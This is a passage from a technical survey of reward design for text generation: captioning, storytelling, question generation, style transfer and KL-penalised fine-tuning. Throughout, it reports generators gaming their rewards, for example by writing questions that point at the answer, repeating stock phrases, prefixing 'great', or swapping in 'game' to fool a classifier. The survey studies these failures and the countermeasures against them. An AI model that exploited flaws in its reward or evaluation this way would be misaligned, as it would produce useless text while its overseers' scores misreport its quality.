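|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 22.4% | 71.7% | 5.9% |
| BLEU reward | 23.4% | 67.9% | 8.7% |
| CIDEr reward | 13.8% | 80.3% | 5.9% |
| Standard adversarial training | 34.3% | 60.5% | 5.2% |
| Learned reward | 38.4% | 54.2% | 7.4% |

In direct comparisons with likelihood training, people found the stories from the learned reward more relevant to the photographs by 62% to 25%, and more expressive by 66% to 19%. The automatic metrics showed almost no difference, with METEOR at 35.0 for the learned reward and 34.8 for likelihood training.

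Most of the improvement seems to come from using a learned reward. Standard adversarial training, whose classifier is also a learned reward, achieved about three quarters of the new method's gain over likelihood training in the first test. In direct comparisons, people still preferred the new method, by 53% to 36% for relevance.

Training with this method became unstable unless the reward network's output was bounded. The reward network also learns what human stories usually look like, which isn't the same as what makes a story good. In the failure that Wang and colleagues discuss, the machine's story lacked the humour and emotion of the human one. Their models also exaggerated patterns in the data. Men appeared about twice as often as women in the training stories but 3.4 times as often in the generated ones, and the ratio of parties to graduations rose from 6.5 to 10.7. They give no separate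 figures for likelihood training, so the learned reward may not have caused this. Whatever the cause, raters who see one story at a time would not notice the exaggeration.

Later storytelling researchers kept looking for better rewards. In *BERT-hLSTMs*, Su, Dai and colleagues (2020) say that those who applied reinforcement learning to the task focused mainly on this search, because the borrowed metrics were either too sparse or open to gaming.

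### Questions that point at the answer

Hosking and Riedel (2019) used both remedies together in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, and neither worked. They trained a network to read a passage with a marked answer and write the question. They kept a likelihood loss throughout reward training and tried several rewards: how well a question-answering program could find the marked answer from the question, the probability a separate language model assigned to the wording, and a discriminator's estimate of how likely it was that a person had written the question. In some runs they kept training the discriminator alongside the generator, as in the storytelling work.

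Most of the rewards rose. When trained on the question-answering reward alone, the network learned to write questions that indicated where the answer was. For a passage on the founders of the United Methodist Church, it wrote "who in anglicans ?" because the word "anglicans" appears in brackets right after the names marked as the answer. The answering program could use that clue, but the separate language model assigned such questions a much lower probability than before. When trained on the language-model reward alone, the network repeated "according to the writings of the church 's founders" in a loop, because a phrase becomes easy to predict once it has appeared.

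Combining the two rewards removed the most obvious faults, because each penalised what the other encouraged, but people still rated the questions lower than the original network's.

| Training (ratings from 1 to 5) | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| Question-answering and language-model rewards | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| The same, with an adversarial discriminator | 2.89 | 2.82 |
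| Human questions | 4.67 | 4.72 |

Hosking and Riedel think that their discriminator never learned a useful difference between human and generated questions, and so added only noise. The raters didn't see questions from a network trained on the discriminator alone, so it might have done better without the other rewards. The storytelling result therefore doesn't prove that learned rewards work in general. The likelihood term was evidently too weak here as well, though they don't give its weight.

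Hosking and Riedel compared the reward scores with human ratings. The question-answering score correlated with ratings of relevance at 0.44, and the language-model score with ratings of fluency at 0.36. Both scores identified the worst questions well but couldn't separate acceptable questions from good ones. *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions* (2020) later found that BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L did not track human ratings of questions well either. Hosking and Riedel suggest using such scores to filter or re-rank questions after a likelihood-trained network has written them. The scores can then reject bad questions, and the generator can't learn to exploit their weaknesses because it isn't trained on them.

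## From 2018: style transfer rewarded by a classifier

Text style transfer means rewriting a text in another style while keeping its meaning. *Text Style Transfer*, a survey by Hu, Lee and colleagues (2020), gives the example of turning "let's hang out on Sunday afternoon!" into "We will arrange a meeting on Sunday afternoon". Translation, captioning and summarisation systems learn from human-written references, but people rarely write the same message in two styles. Without such pairs, there is no reference for BLEU to compare with and no ready-made likelihood term to keep the text fluent.

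However, large collections of sentences with style labels do exist. The most popular has about 450,000 sentences from Yelp reviews, which researchers label positive or negative according to the reviewer's star rating. A classifier trained on these labels can score any new sentence, so its confidence that the output has the target style became the usual reward. Another common collection has informal sentences from a question-and-answer forum, each with a formal version written by a person. Many researchers ignore the pairing during training and use it only for testing.

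In practice, a style is whatever the labels record. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that turning a complaint into praise arguably changes its meaning too. "Keeping the content" of a review therefore means keeping everything except the opinion, which is hard to separate from the rest. For example, most people like pizza, so the word "pizza" suggests a positive review.

### What satisfies a style classifier

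For an input $x$ and an output $y$, the basic reward is

$$r(y)=P(\text{target style}\mid y).$$

The input $x$ doesn't appear in it, so the same sentence scores highest for every input.

A program can get a high style score without rewriting its input. Luo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, tested an older program that just looks up a similar sentence among reviews of the opposite sentiment. It had the highest style accuracy of the 11 systems they compared, at 96.0%, but a BLEU score of only 2.9 against human rewrites.

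Stock phrases score nearly as well with a classifier. In *Unpaired Sentiment-to-Sentiment Translation*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2018) print the outputs of a 2017 system trained without reinforcement learning. It wrote "Don't go to this place" for both a review of a clean restaurant and one about buying clothes. A classifier found the right sentiment in 93.2% of the system's outputs, but their BLEU score against the source sentences was 1.17.

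Policy-gradient training produced similar faults even when the reward also covered content. One of Luo and colleagues' models, trained on rewards alone, changed "really slow and lazy service" to "really great and great service". Xu and colleagues' system turned a complaint about a sandwich that came without its mushrooms into "Thanks for the beef and spring bba". No single word in that complaint carries the negative opinion, so the system had no obvious word to replace.

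### Averages and harmonic means

Adding a content reward means choosing how to combine two scores. Suppose both run from 0 to 1, and consider four possible outputs.

| Output | Style | Content | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.095 |
| Unchanged copy of the input | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.525 | 0.095 |
| Honest but cautious rewrite | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.495 |
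| Copy with one strong word added | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.925 | 0.924 |

The average ranks the stock phrase and the copy above the honest rewrite. The harmonic mean, $2sc/(s+c)$ for style $s$ and content $c$, scores both far below the rewrite because a low score for either style or content makes the result low. It also changes how much the generator gains from improving each score. For the stock phrase, a small increase in content raises the harmonic mean about 390 times as much as an equal increase in style, while either increase raises the average by the same amount.

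If every sampled output has a content score near zero, the harmonic mean makes every reward near zero too, so the policy gradient provides little training signal. The harmonic mean also doesn't prevent the failure in the last row of the table, where the output scores well on both measures without being a real rewrite.

Xu and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both used a weighted version,

$$R=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,c\,s}{\beta^2c+s},\qquad\beta=0.5,$$

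which gives content 80% of the weight and style 20%. It lowers the stock phrase's reward to 0.06 but raises the copy's to 0.21, so it is stricter about lost content than about an unchanged style.

### Rebuilding the original sentence

Xu and colleagues used two networks. One deletes the emotional words from a review, and the other writes a complete sentence from the remaining words and a specified sentiment. The second network can train by maximising likelihood without paired data, because it learns to rebuild the original review. To transfer the style, the program gives this network the opposite sentiment.

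Deleting a word is a discrete choice, so training the first network requires a policy gradient. The reward combines a classifier's confidence, $s$, with the BLEU score of the output, $c$. The total reward is the sum of the results for two outputs, one with the original sentiment and one with the opposite sentiment.

| Training (Yelp) | Style accuracy | BLEU against the source |
|---|---|---|
| Writing network alone | 41.8% | 25.7 |
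| Both networks, pre-training only | 70.6% | 17.0 |
| Both networks, reward training without pre-training | 85.7% | 1.1 |
| Both networks, pre-training and reward training | 80.0% | 22.5 |

After pre-training, training with the reward improved both scores. Without pre-training, the system reached the highest style accuracy but lost nearly all content, even though the reward included BLEU. Xu and colleagues explain that two randomly initialised networks can hardly learn from each other. The harmonic mean may have made this worse. If the untrained first network deletes most of the content, the second learns to write a typical review of the requested sentiment, and BLEU is then so close to zero that the reward is almost the same whichever words the first network deletes.

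Luo and colleagues instead trained two generators, one for each direction. Their content reward is the probability that the reverse generator assigns to the original sentence when it receives the rewrite:

$$c=P_{\text{reverse}}(x\mid y).$$

This uses the round trip from back-translation and tolerates paraphrase better than word matching does. But it measures how easily the reverse generator can undo the change, which isn't quite the same as whether the meaning survived. For example, adding "great" to the front of a complaint is very easy to undo, even if it changes the meaning.

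They also kept a likelihood term without paired data. The reverse generator turns a real positive review into an artificial negative one, and the forward generator learns to produce the real review from the artificial one. The training target is therefore always human text, though the input may be clumsy. At first, training alternates one likelihood step with one reward step. The likelihood steps gradually become rarer, falling to one per hundred reward steps after about 48,000 iterations.

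Three annotators rated the Yelp outputs from 1 to 5 on three criteria, and a rewrite counted as successful if it scored at least 4 on all of them.

| Training | Style | Content | Fluency | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 3.45 | 4.19 | 4.31 | 41% |
| Rewards only | 4.29 | 4.08 | 3.73 | 43% |
| Both | 4.11 | 4.33 | 4.31 | 54% |

Training on the rewards alone made the text less fluent, and adding a likelihood term restored its fluency. Paulus and colleagues saw the same pattern in their summaries, though their loss of fluency was much larger. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues trained a version with only one of their two rewards, so we can't tell from the comparison what the content reward contributed.

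### Similarity and fluency as rewards

Gong, Bhat and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus*, added a reward for fluency and combined the three scores as a weighted sum,

$$f=f_{\text{style}}+0.5\,f_{\text{content}}+0.5\,f_{\text{fluency}}.$$

The content score is the negative of the word mover's distance, divided by sentence length. This distance measures how far the words of one sentence must move to match the words of the other, in a space where words with similar meanings are close together. The fluency score is the average log-probability per word under a language model trained on text in the target style.

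The effect of each weight in such a sum depends on the scale of the score it multiplies. Gong and colleagues also used their reward to score two older systems, one of which had turned a complaint about declining service into "Food is the best staff". When making negative reviews positive, that system averaged −1.412 for content, compared with −1.293 for the other, which also kept content better by a separate measure. The sum halves this difference to 0.06, while the classifier can add up to 1. A generator could therefore lose a good deal of content and still get a higher reward if the classifier became only slightly more confident. Some later systems avoid the problem by normalising the rewards before adding them.

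The fluency score may even encourage stock phrases, because a language model trained on positive reviews gives high probability to phrases common in them. Halving a sentence's perplexity adds about 0.35 to the reward. The style and fluency scores then both favour "Great food and great service!", and only the weak content term counts against it.

The system did not collapse onto such phrases, possibly because Gong and colleagues pre-trained the generator to reproduce target-style sentences exactly, so reward training began with a model that copied its input. They also found that a classifier trained only once, before reward training, did not bring the outputs fully into the target style. They therefore kept training it to separate human sentences in the target style from the generator's latest outputs, much as Wang and colleagues did for stories. The continued training would also discourage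 stock phrases.

Human evaluations of this system disagree sharply. Gong and colleagues' raters gave its content an average of about 5 out of 6 for both sentiment and formality. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation* (Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran, 2022), raters gave its formality rewrites 1.75 out of 5 for content and judged 6% of them successful by the standard Luo and colleagues used. These raters also saw the outputs of competing systems, which probably made them stricter, but this can hardly explain the whole difference. Gong and colleagues did not retrain their system with any of the three rewards left out.

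### Separating the rewards, with paired examples

The clearest tests of individual rewards come from researchers who did use the paired formality data. They could keep an ordinary likelihood loss throughout and compute BLEU against a human rewrite. Sancheti, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Rewards Framework for Text Style Transfer*, minimised

$$L=L_{\text{likelihood}}+0.125\,L_{\text{BLEU}}+L_{\text{style}}.$$

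The BLEU term is self-critical training, and the style term is the negative logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the target style.

*Thank you BART! Rewarding Pre-Trained Models Improves Formality Style Transfer* (Lai, Toral and Nissim, 2021) applies similar rewards to GPT-2 and BART, two networks already trained on large amounts of general text. Its style reward is the classifier's probability for the target style minus its probability for the source style. Its BLEU reward is 0.2 times the difference in BLEU between the greedy output and a sampled one.

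The table shows results for forum posts about entertainment and music. The two studies' BLEU scores are not comparable, because Sancheti and colleagues used one reference per sentence and Lai and colleagues used four.

| Training | Sancheti: BLEU / style accuracy | GPT-2: BLEU / style accuracy | BART: BLEU / style accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 26.3 / 77.4% | 54.9 / 82.1% | 57.8 / 78.4% |
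| With style reward | 24.0 / 80.1% | 54.3 / 91.7% | 57.1 / 84.1% |
| With BLEU reward | 27.2 / 74.9% | 54.6 / 82.2% | 57.6 / 77.7% |
| With both | 25.9 / 77.2% | 54.2 / 92.3% | 57.7 / 85.9% |

In Sancheti and colleagues' system, rewarding BLEU raised BLEU but lowered style accuracy, and rewarding style did the reverse. Using both rewards together left both scores almost exactly where they were after likelihood training. Applying the rewards one after the other favoured the score rewarded last. With style first and BLEU second, BLEU rose to 28.6 and style accuracy fell to 72.3%.

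On 50 outputs, annotators nevertheless preferred this last version's content to that of likelihood training in 70% of comparisons, and its style in 89%, even though the classifier had scored its style about five points lower. At least for these sentences, the classifier was a poor guide to what readers consider formal. The annotators didn't rate the versions trained with a single reward.

The same method made dull reviews sound more exciting, with occasional lapses. One output contains "if you're in the phoenix area" both before and after "this is a great choice".

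For the pre-trained networks, the style reward raised style accuracy by 6 to 10 points across two topic areas and lowered BLEU by at most 0.7 points. The BLEU reward on its own changed almost nothing, which Lai and colleagues suggest is because pre-training already preserves content. There could also be a simpler reason, which is that their printed formula subtracts the sampled output's BLEU from the greedy output's. That is right for a loss, but as a reward it would favour samples that score worse than the greedy output. This is probably a slip in the notation, but if the code did the same, the BLEU reward could not have helped. They had no human raters, so nobody knows whether readers would have noticed the improvement in style.

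### Rewards for copying

Without paired data, BLEU can only compare the output with the source sentence, so an exact copy gets a perfect score, and any change of style lowers the score, even when it is necessary. *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards* (Liu, Neubig and Wieting, 2020) reports that when people rewrote Yelp reviews in the opposite sentiment, their versions scored only 22.5 BLEU against the originals. A generator trained on this reward would learn to change much less than a person does.

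Using human rewrites as references doesn't remove the problem. Liu and colleagues also scored the unchanged reviews against the human versions, and these copies reached 22.5 BLEU, while the best of the seven systems in the comparison scored 20.7. A classifier can detect this failure, as it found the target sentiment in only 4.1% of the copies. But a higher BLEU score on this test may just mean that a system changed less of the text.

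A generator that starts out copying its input has trouble learning to change the style. Upadhyay and colleagues trained one starting model to reproduce its input, and raters judged only 2% of its Yelp outputs successful, despite excellent scores for content and fluency. Reward training raised this to 14%. The same training raised the success rate of their best starting model from 36% to 60%.

Their reward was an attempt to stop style and content from competing over the same words. A classifier network first marks the words that most influence its verdict. Each marked word earns

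$$P(\text{target style}\mid y)-0.5$$

and has no content reward. Every other word earns a content score between −1 and 1, depending on how many of the short word sequences around it also occur near the same position in the source. All words earn a small fluency reward. Replacing "slow" with "quick" therefore costs nothing, while replacing "service" with "pizza" does.

The researchers compared this with the method of Gong and colleagues, which scores each word by random completion, as the SPIDEr captioning system does. Both versions started from the same model, which had a 24% success rate on Yelp. Random completion raised this to 29%, and the word-by-word rewards raised it to 48%. On formality, the starting rate of 13% rose to 17% and 40% respectively. But the random-completion version also applied the content reward to style words, which may explain some of the difference. In a third version,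 every word received both rewards, in proportions set by the classifier's attention. It reached 42% on Yelp and 37% on formality, which suggests that strictly separating the words matters less than rewarding each one directly.

### One word at the front of the sentence

A text generator can satisfy both the style and content rewards and still fail. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Yelp reviews, using a classifier to reward style and a similarity score to reward content. To compute the similarity score, they averaged the word-piece vectors in each sentence, took the cosine between the two averages, and adjusted for length.

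Instead of using a policy gradient, they gave the classifier an average of all word vectors, weighted by the generator's probabilities, in place of a single chosen word. This average changes smoothly with those probabilities, so the classifier's reward has a gradient for every word. The method avoids the problem of discrete choices but doesn't correct flaws in the classifier.

The generator learned to put a strongly emotional word at the start and leave the rest nearly unchanged. One such output reads "great this was my first stop in looking for a wedding dress". The classifier used for testing assigned the target sentiment to 95.2% of outputs, but to only 58.4% after Liu and colleagues deleted the first word of each.

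This trick works especially well with BLEU, as one of their examples shows. The source sentence, "just a frozen patty cooked like a home one", has ten tokens including the full stop.

| Rewrite | Matches for n = 1, 2, 3, 4 | BLEU against the source | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| great a frozen patty cooked like a home one | 9/10, 8/9, 7/8, 6/7 | 88.0 | 94.6 |
| just a great patty cooked like a home one | 9/10, 7/9, 5/8, 4/7 | 70.7 | 88.5 |

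Both rewrites replace one word with "great". A word at the edge of a sentence belongs to only one n-gram of each length, while a word in the middle belongs to several, so the ungrammatical change at the start lowers BLEU much less. The ungrammatical rewrite scores 17 points higher than the other on BLEU and 6 points higher on similarity. A generator trained with BLEU as its content reward wrote more of these ungrammatical openings than one trained with similarity.

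A fluency reward based on perplexity was not enough to stop them, because perplexity averages over the whole sentence and one odd word changes it little. Liu and colleagues therefore added a discriminator, trained against the generator to recognise its outputs. It can easily detect outputs that all begin with "great". With this addition, deleting the first word lowered accuracy only from 94.2% to 88.2%.

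They also varied the other rewards on Yelp. Every version started from a model trained to rebuild the original sentence after a round trip.

| Further training | Style accuracy | Perplexity | BLEU against the source | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 392 | 51.2 | 76.2 |
| Similarity, no fluency rewards | 92.1% | 348 | 51.4 | 79.8 |
| BLEU and fluency rewards | 91.3% | 315 | 59.4 | 81.8 |
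| Similarity and fluency rewards | 94.2% | 292 | 52.6 | 81.6 |

Replacing the similarity reward with BLEU raised the BLEU score by almost seven points but hardly changed the similarity score. The extra word matches probably reflect more copying rather than better preservation of meaning. Removing the fluency rewards made perplexity worse and slightly lowered the other scores.

Human raters did not score these versions separately, but they compared the final system with earlier ones on scales from 1 to 3. On Yelp, it scored about the same as a system trained without reinforcement learning. Both received 2.42 for style, and the final system received 2.04 for content, against 2.02 for the other. On Amazon reviews and on formality, its overall rating was significantly better than its competitors'.

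### Beef bolognese in the game

On the Amazon reviews, the generator exploited another flaw, this time in the training data. The word "game" occurs 7,548 times in negative reviews and 58 times in positive ones, while "phone" appears mostly in positive ones. A classifier trained on this collection learns to associate "game" with negative reviews. With a fixed classifier as the reward, the generator learned to swap nouns. It changed "i made beef bolognese in the oven" to "i made beef bolognese in the game" and left "it turned out wonderfully" unchanged. In rewriting 500 positive reviews, it used "game" 291 times, compared with once in the human rewrites.

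This model's style accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 62.2% for the final system, in which the classifier kept learning during training. As the generator came to rely on "game", the updated classifier stopped rewarding the word. This only partly fixed the problem, since the final system still wrote "game" 26 times in the same 500 reviews.

Continuing to train the classifier, as Gong and colleagues also had to do, addresses the cause of this kind of gaming. In 2019, researchers began using another approach, a KL penalty, with sentiment rewards.

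### Classifiers as judges of what they trained

Most of these studies also use a classifier to evaluate style. Sancheti et al. used the same classifiers for the reward and the evaluation, while Luo et al. and Lai et al. used classifiers of the same design for both. A generator that exploits a quirk of such a classifier raises both its reward and its published score.

Testing with a different classifier from the one used for the reward is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Liu and colleagues used one type of network for the reward and another for testing, but the sentences beginning with "great" still passed. On the Amazon data they also tried a third type, based on BERT, which found the target sentiment in 70.4% of the outputs with swapped nouns, 57.6% of the final system's outputs and only 51.3% of the human rewrites. All three classifiers were trained on the same reviews, so they learned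 the same accidental clues.

The test classifiers of Luo and colleagues and Upadhyay and colleagues are right about at least 95% of ordinary Yelp reviews, but they recognise the target sentiment in only about 75% of the reviews that people rewrote. A good rewrite reverses a review's opinion but keeps its topic and most of its wording, and few sentences in the training data look like that. The classifier reward therefore discourages some correct rewrites, and a system that scores well above 75% has probably learned to do something other than write as people do.

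In Upadhyay and colleagues' tests the classifier and the raters put machine and human in opposite orders.

| Rewrites | Classifier's style accuracy | Raters' style score (1 to 5) | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, reward-trained system | 96.8% | 4.45 | 63% |
| Yelp, people | 75.0% | 4.79 | 81% |
| Formality, reward-trained system | 98.9% | 4.32 | 48% |
| Formality, people | 86.4% | 4.65 | 54% |

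Classifier scores can help compare systems when the differences in quality are large. Luo and colleagues had people rate seven systems on Yelp, ranging from very poor to fairly good, and classifier accuracy correlated with the style ratings at 0.89. On formality the correlation was 0.68, which is not significant with so few systems. Classifier scores were less reliable for comparing stronger systems. On Amazon, one earlier system scored 79.9% and Liu and colleagues' final system 62.2%, but raters slightly preferred the style of the latter, by 2.09 to 1.98. Liu and colleagues had found settings that gave their system higher automatic scores, but higher scores did not always mean better text, so they also read the outputs before choosing the reward weights.

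## From 2019: penalties for moving away from the starting model

Penalising distance from the starting model works with any reward, whereas training a classifier alongside the generator works only when the reward is a network that engineers can keep retraining. A likelihood-trained generator hardly ever writes "i made beef bolognese in the game", so if such sentences become common during training, something has probably gone wrong. The penalty lowers the generator's reward as it makes these sentences more likely than the starting model did.

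### Measuring the distance

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If $p_0$ is the starting model and $p_\theta$ the generator in training, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}.$$

This is the average rise in log-probability since the start of training, over texts the generator now writes. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the ferry example, the single update that favoured candidate A moved the generator by about 0.01 nats. Putting all the probability on A, which started at 0.30, would move it by $-\log 0.30=1.20$ nats.

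Training with a KL penalty maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of each nat. In practice, the program deducts $\beta\log(p_\theta/p_0)$ from the reward of each sampled text, which requires a frozen copy of the starting model but no human-written references.

The deduction has two parts, since $-\beta\log(p_\theta/p_0)=\beta\log p_0-\beta\log p_\theta$. The first favours text that was already probable under the starting model. The second favours variety, because a text's reward falls as the generator becomes more likely to produce it. Earlier systems had used similar terms separately. Gong and colleagues' fluency reward resembles the first part, and the bonus for improbable stories in Wang and colleagues' storytelling system is the second.

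### Melodies and molecules

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, used the penalty to train a melody generator. They first trained it by likelihood on 30,000 songs, after which 63% of its notes belonged to passages that repeated one note excessively. They then rewarded it for following rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key and returning to a motif. Jaques and colleagues considered these rules an incomplete description of good music, so they wanted the generator to keep most of what it had learned from real songs.

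All three training algorithms reduced excessive repetition to almost nothing and raised the share of notes in a motif from 6% to around 70% or more. In 192 pairwise comparisons, listeners significantly preferred melodies from each of the three versions to the original generator's.

For comparison, Jaques and colleagues trained a generator on the rules alone. The starting model gave this generator's notes an average probability of about 0.026, the same as for random choices among the 38 possible notes and rests. The generator had apparently lost everything it had learned from real songs. Listeners did not rate its melodies, so the experiment doesn't show how bad they sounded.

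The same method worked less well on molecules, which chemists can write as strings of characters. The generator earned high rewards by repeating "N" or writing a long chain of "C", the symbol for carbon, so Jaques and colleagues added rules against both. The final system still preferred simple, carbon-heavy molecules, which the penalty did little to discourage because carbon was already very common in the starting model's output. The share of valid strings rose from 30% to 36%, but a standard estimate of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42, even though it was part of the reward.

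### Gibberish that scores 99.97%

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to GPT-2. In one experiment, the model continued excerpts from novels. The reward was the log odds that the text was positive, as estimated by a classifier trained on Amazon reviews.

Without the penalty, the model responded to every published excerpt with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive. Adding only a bonus for variety produced more varied gibberish, which recombined phrases such as "Love this ride instantly" and received the same score. With the full penalty, the model wrote ordinary sentences such as "He was a real hero to the people in town."

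The same $\beta$ can lead to quite different divergences in different runs, so Ziegler and colleagues often set a target divergence and let the program adjust $\beta$. The program raises $\beta$ by up to 2% per step when the divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below. For positive continuations chosen by people, the target was 10 nats. At that divergence, the trained model gives a 24-token continuation that it writes about 22,000 times the probability that the starting model did, on a geometric average, or about 1.5 times per token.

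In those runs, the reward came from a network trained on people's choices among four continuations. Labellers preferred the resulting text to the starting model's in 88% of comparisons, and to text from the model trained on the review classifier in 77%. The penalty had made that model's text readable, but a classifier of product reviews was still a poor measure of how happy a piece of fiction was.

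After training on 60,000 human choices, the summarisation model mostly copied whole sentences from its source. Copied sentences made up 98% of its summaries of news articles and 71% of its summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written references 84% of the time for news and 96% of the time for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the labellers were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The copied summaries were indeed accurate in 29 of the 30 news examples that the researchers checked, compared with 6 of 30 for the starting model. A KL penalty was unlikely to prevent the copying, because the sentences were fluent and the starting model already copied some of the time.

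A programming error once reversed the sign of the reward. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to produce it whatever the opening. Its sentences were still coherent because the penalty kept the model close to natural language.

### The best distribution under a penalty

Expected reward is linear in the output probabilities, which is why its maximum puts everything on the top-scoring text. The penalty adds a curved term and so moves the maximum. Define

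$$p^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the penalised objective cancels $p_0$ and leaves

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the generator. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best generator is $p^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this short proof for any $\beta$ and notes that the result was already known in control theory. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and $p^*$ as the posterior.

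The formula can be tried on two sentences. A good one has a starting probability of $10^{-4}$ and a reward of 0.6. A broken one has a starting probability of $10^{-8}$, but a flaw in the metric gives it a reward of 1.0. Their relative probability at the optimum is

$$\frac{p^*(\text{broken})}{p^*(\text{good})}=\frac{10^{-8}}{10^{-4}}\;e^{(1.0-0.6)/\beta}.$$

| $\beta$ | Boost from the extra 0.4 of reward | Broken sentence relative to good one |
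|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | 0.005 |
| 0.043 | about 10,000 | about 1 |
| 0.02 | 485 million | 48,500 |

So lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.02 takes the broken sentence from rare to dominant. The crossover is at $\beta=0.4/\log 10^4\approx0.043$. Multiplying the reward by five has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by five, so a $\beta$ that works for one metric may not work for another.

At the optimum, texts with equal rewards keep their starting proportions, so if a thousand sentences have the same reward, the generator isn't pushed towards one of them. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no text can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as probable as it was at the start, a factor of about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

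However, that limit applies to single texts, and there are many ways to break a sentence. Suppose there are 1,000 broken sentences like the one above, which together start with a tenth of the good sentence's probability. At $\beta=0.1$, they end up with 5.5 times its probability, even though each is still much rarer. The formula also doesn't protect against a bad text that was likely to begin with. A stock phrase with a starting probability of $10^{-4}$ and a reward of 1.0 becomes 55 times as probable as the good sentence. With learned metrics, some gaming remains even under a strong penalty.

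Training may also stop before reaching $p^*$. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum without training, by drawing many continuations from the starting model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million training samples, their generators' reward was clearly lower than the optimum at the same distance from the starting model, and longer training closed most of the gap. The weighting method could replace training, but at small $\beta$ it needs too many samples to be practical.

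Korbak and colleagues admit that the theory gives little help in choosing $\beta$. They cite experiments in which reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. At that rate, increasing the divergence from 1 nat to 4 adds as much reward as increasing it from 4 to 9, so each further nat adds less.

### A penalty compared with a likelihood term

Likelihood training also minimises a KL divergence, but in the opposite direction. It minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{human}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$, an average over texts that people wrote. Giving a reference a tiny probability raises this loss sharply, while giving probability to nonsense raises it only indirectly, by leaving less for the references. The KL penalty averages over the generator's own samples, so any text it writes that the starting model would hardly ever have written adds a lot to the penalty. The penalty increases little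 if the generator stops writing some of the things the starting model used to write.

The penalty therefore applies to continuations of the generator's own mistakes, where exposure bias causes problems. It also works without reference texts. But it can only keep the generator close to the starting model, while a likelihood term can still help the generator learn from human text.

The two methods also fail differently as the reward for bad writing grows. The table uses the earlier example of a choice between completing a sentence and leaving a fragment that earns extra reward. It compares the mixture that Paulus and colleagues used for summaries with a penalty of $\beta=0.01$, assuming that the starting model completes the sentence 99% of the time.

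| Extra reward for the fragment | Sentence completed, likelihood term | Sentence completed, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16% | 97% |
| 0.05 | 3.2% | 40% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 0.4% |

Different weights would change these numbers but not the shape of either decline. Under the likelihood term, doubling the extra reward halves the chance of a complete sentence. Under the KL penalty, that chance stays high for a while as the extra reward grows and then falls exponentially, so the penalty can look safe in tests with a mild flaw and fail abruptly with a worse one.

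### Fixing a target in advance

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, started from the distribution they wanted and gave up on maximising a reward. If every output must meet some condition, such as containing the word "amazing", their target is

$$p(y)\propto p_0(y)\,b(y),$$

where $b(y)$ is 1 for texts that meet the condition and 0 for the rest. This is simply GPT-2's own output with the unsuitable texts removed. Of all the distributions that meet the condition, it has the smallest KL divergence from GPT-2.

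To train a generator towards the target distribution, the method samples texts from a proposal model $q$ and raises the log-probability of each with a weight of $p_0(y)\,b(y)/q(y)$. At first the proposal is GPT-2, so the weight is 1 for suitable texts and 0 for the others, and this amounts to likelihood training on GPT-2's suitable outputs. That is slow for a word like "Wikileaks", which occurs in fewer than one output in 10,000, so the generator replaces the proposal once it is closer to the target. If the new proposal writes a text ten times as often as GPT-2 did, that text gets a tenth of the weight. Plain REINFORCE with $b$ as its reward has no such correction, so texts that happen to become common are sampled more often and therefore reinforced more.

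Khalifa and colleagues compared the methods on 17 conditions, which involved single words, word lists and classifiers for properties such as "very positive". REINFORCE soon met the conditions almost every time, but it moved very far from GPT-2 and lost most of its variety. Ziegler and colleagues' method met them slightly more often than the fixed-target method did, although its outputs were less varied and its training was less stable. The fixed-target method stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the best diversity scores overall, but some of its outputs still failed the condition when training ended.

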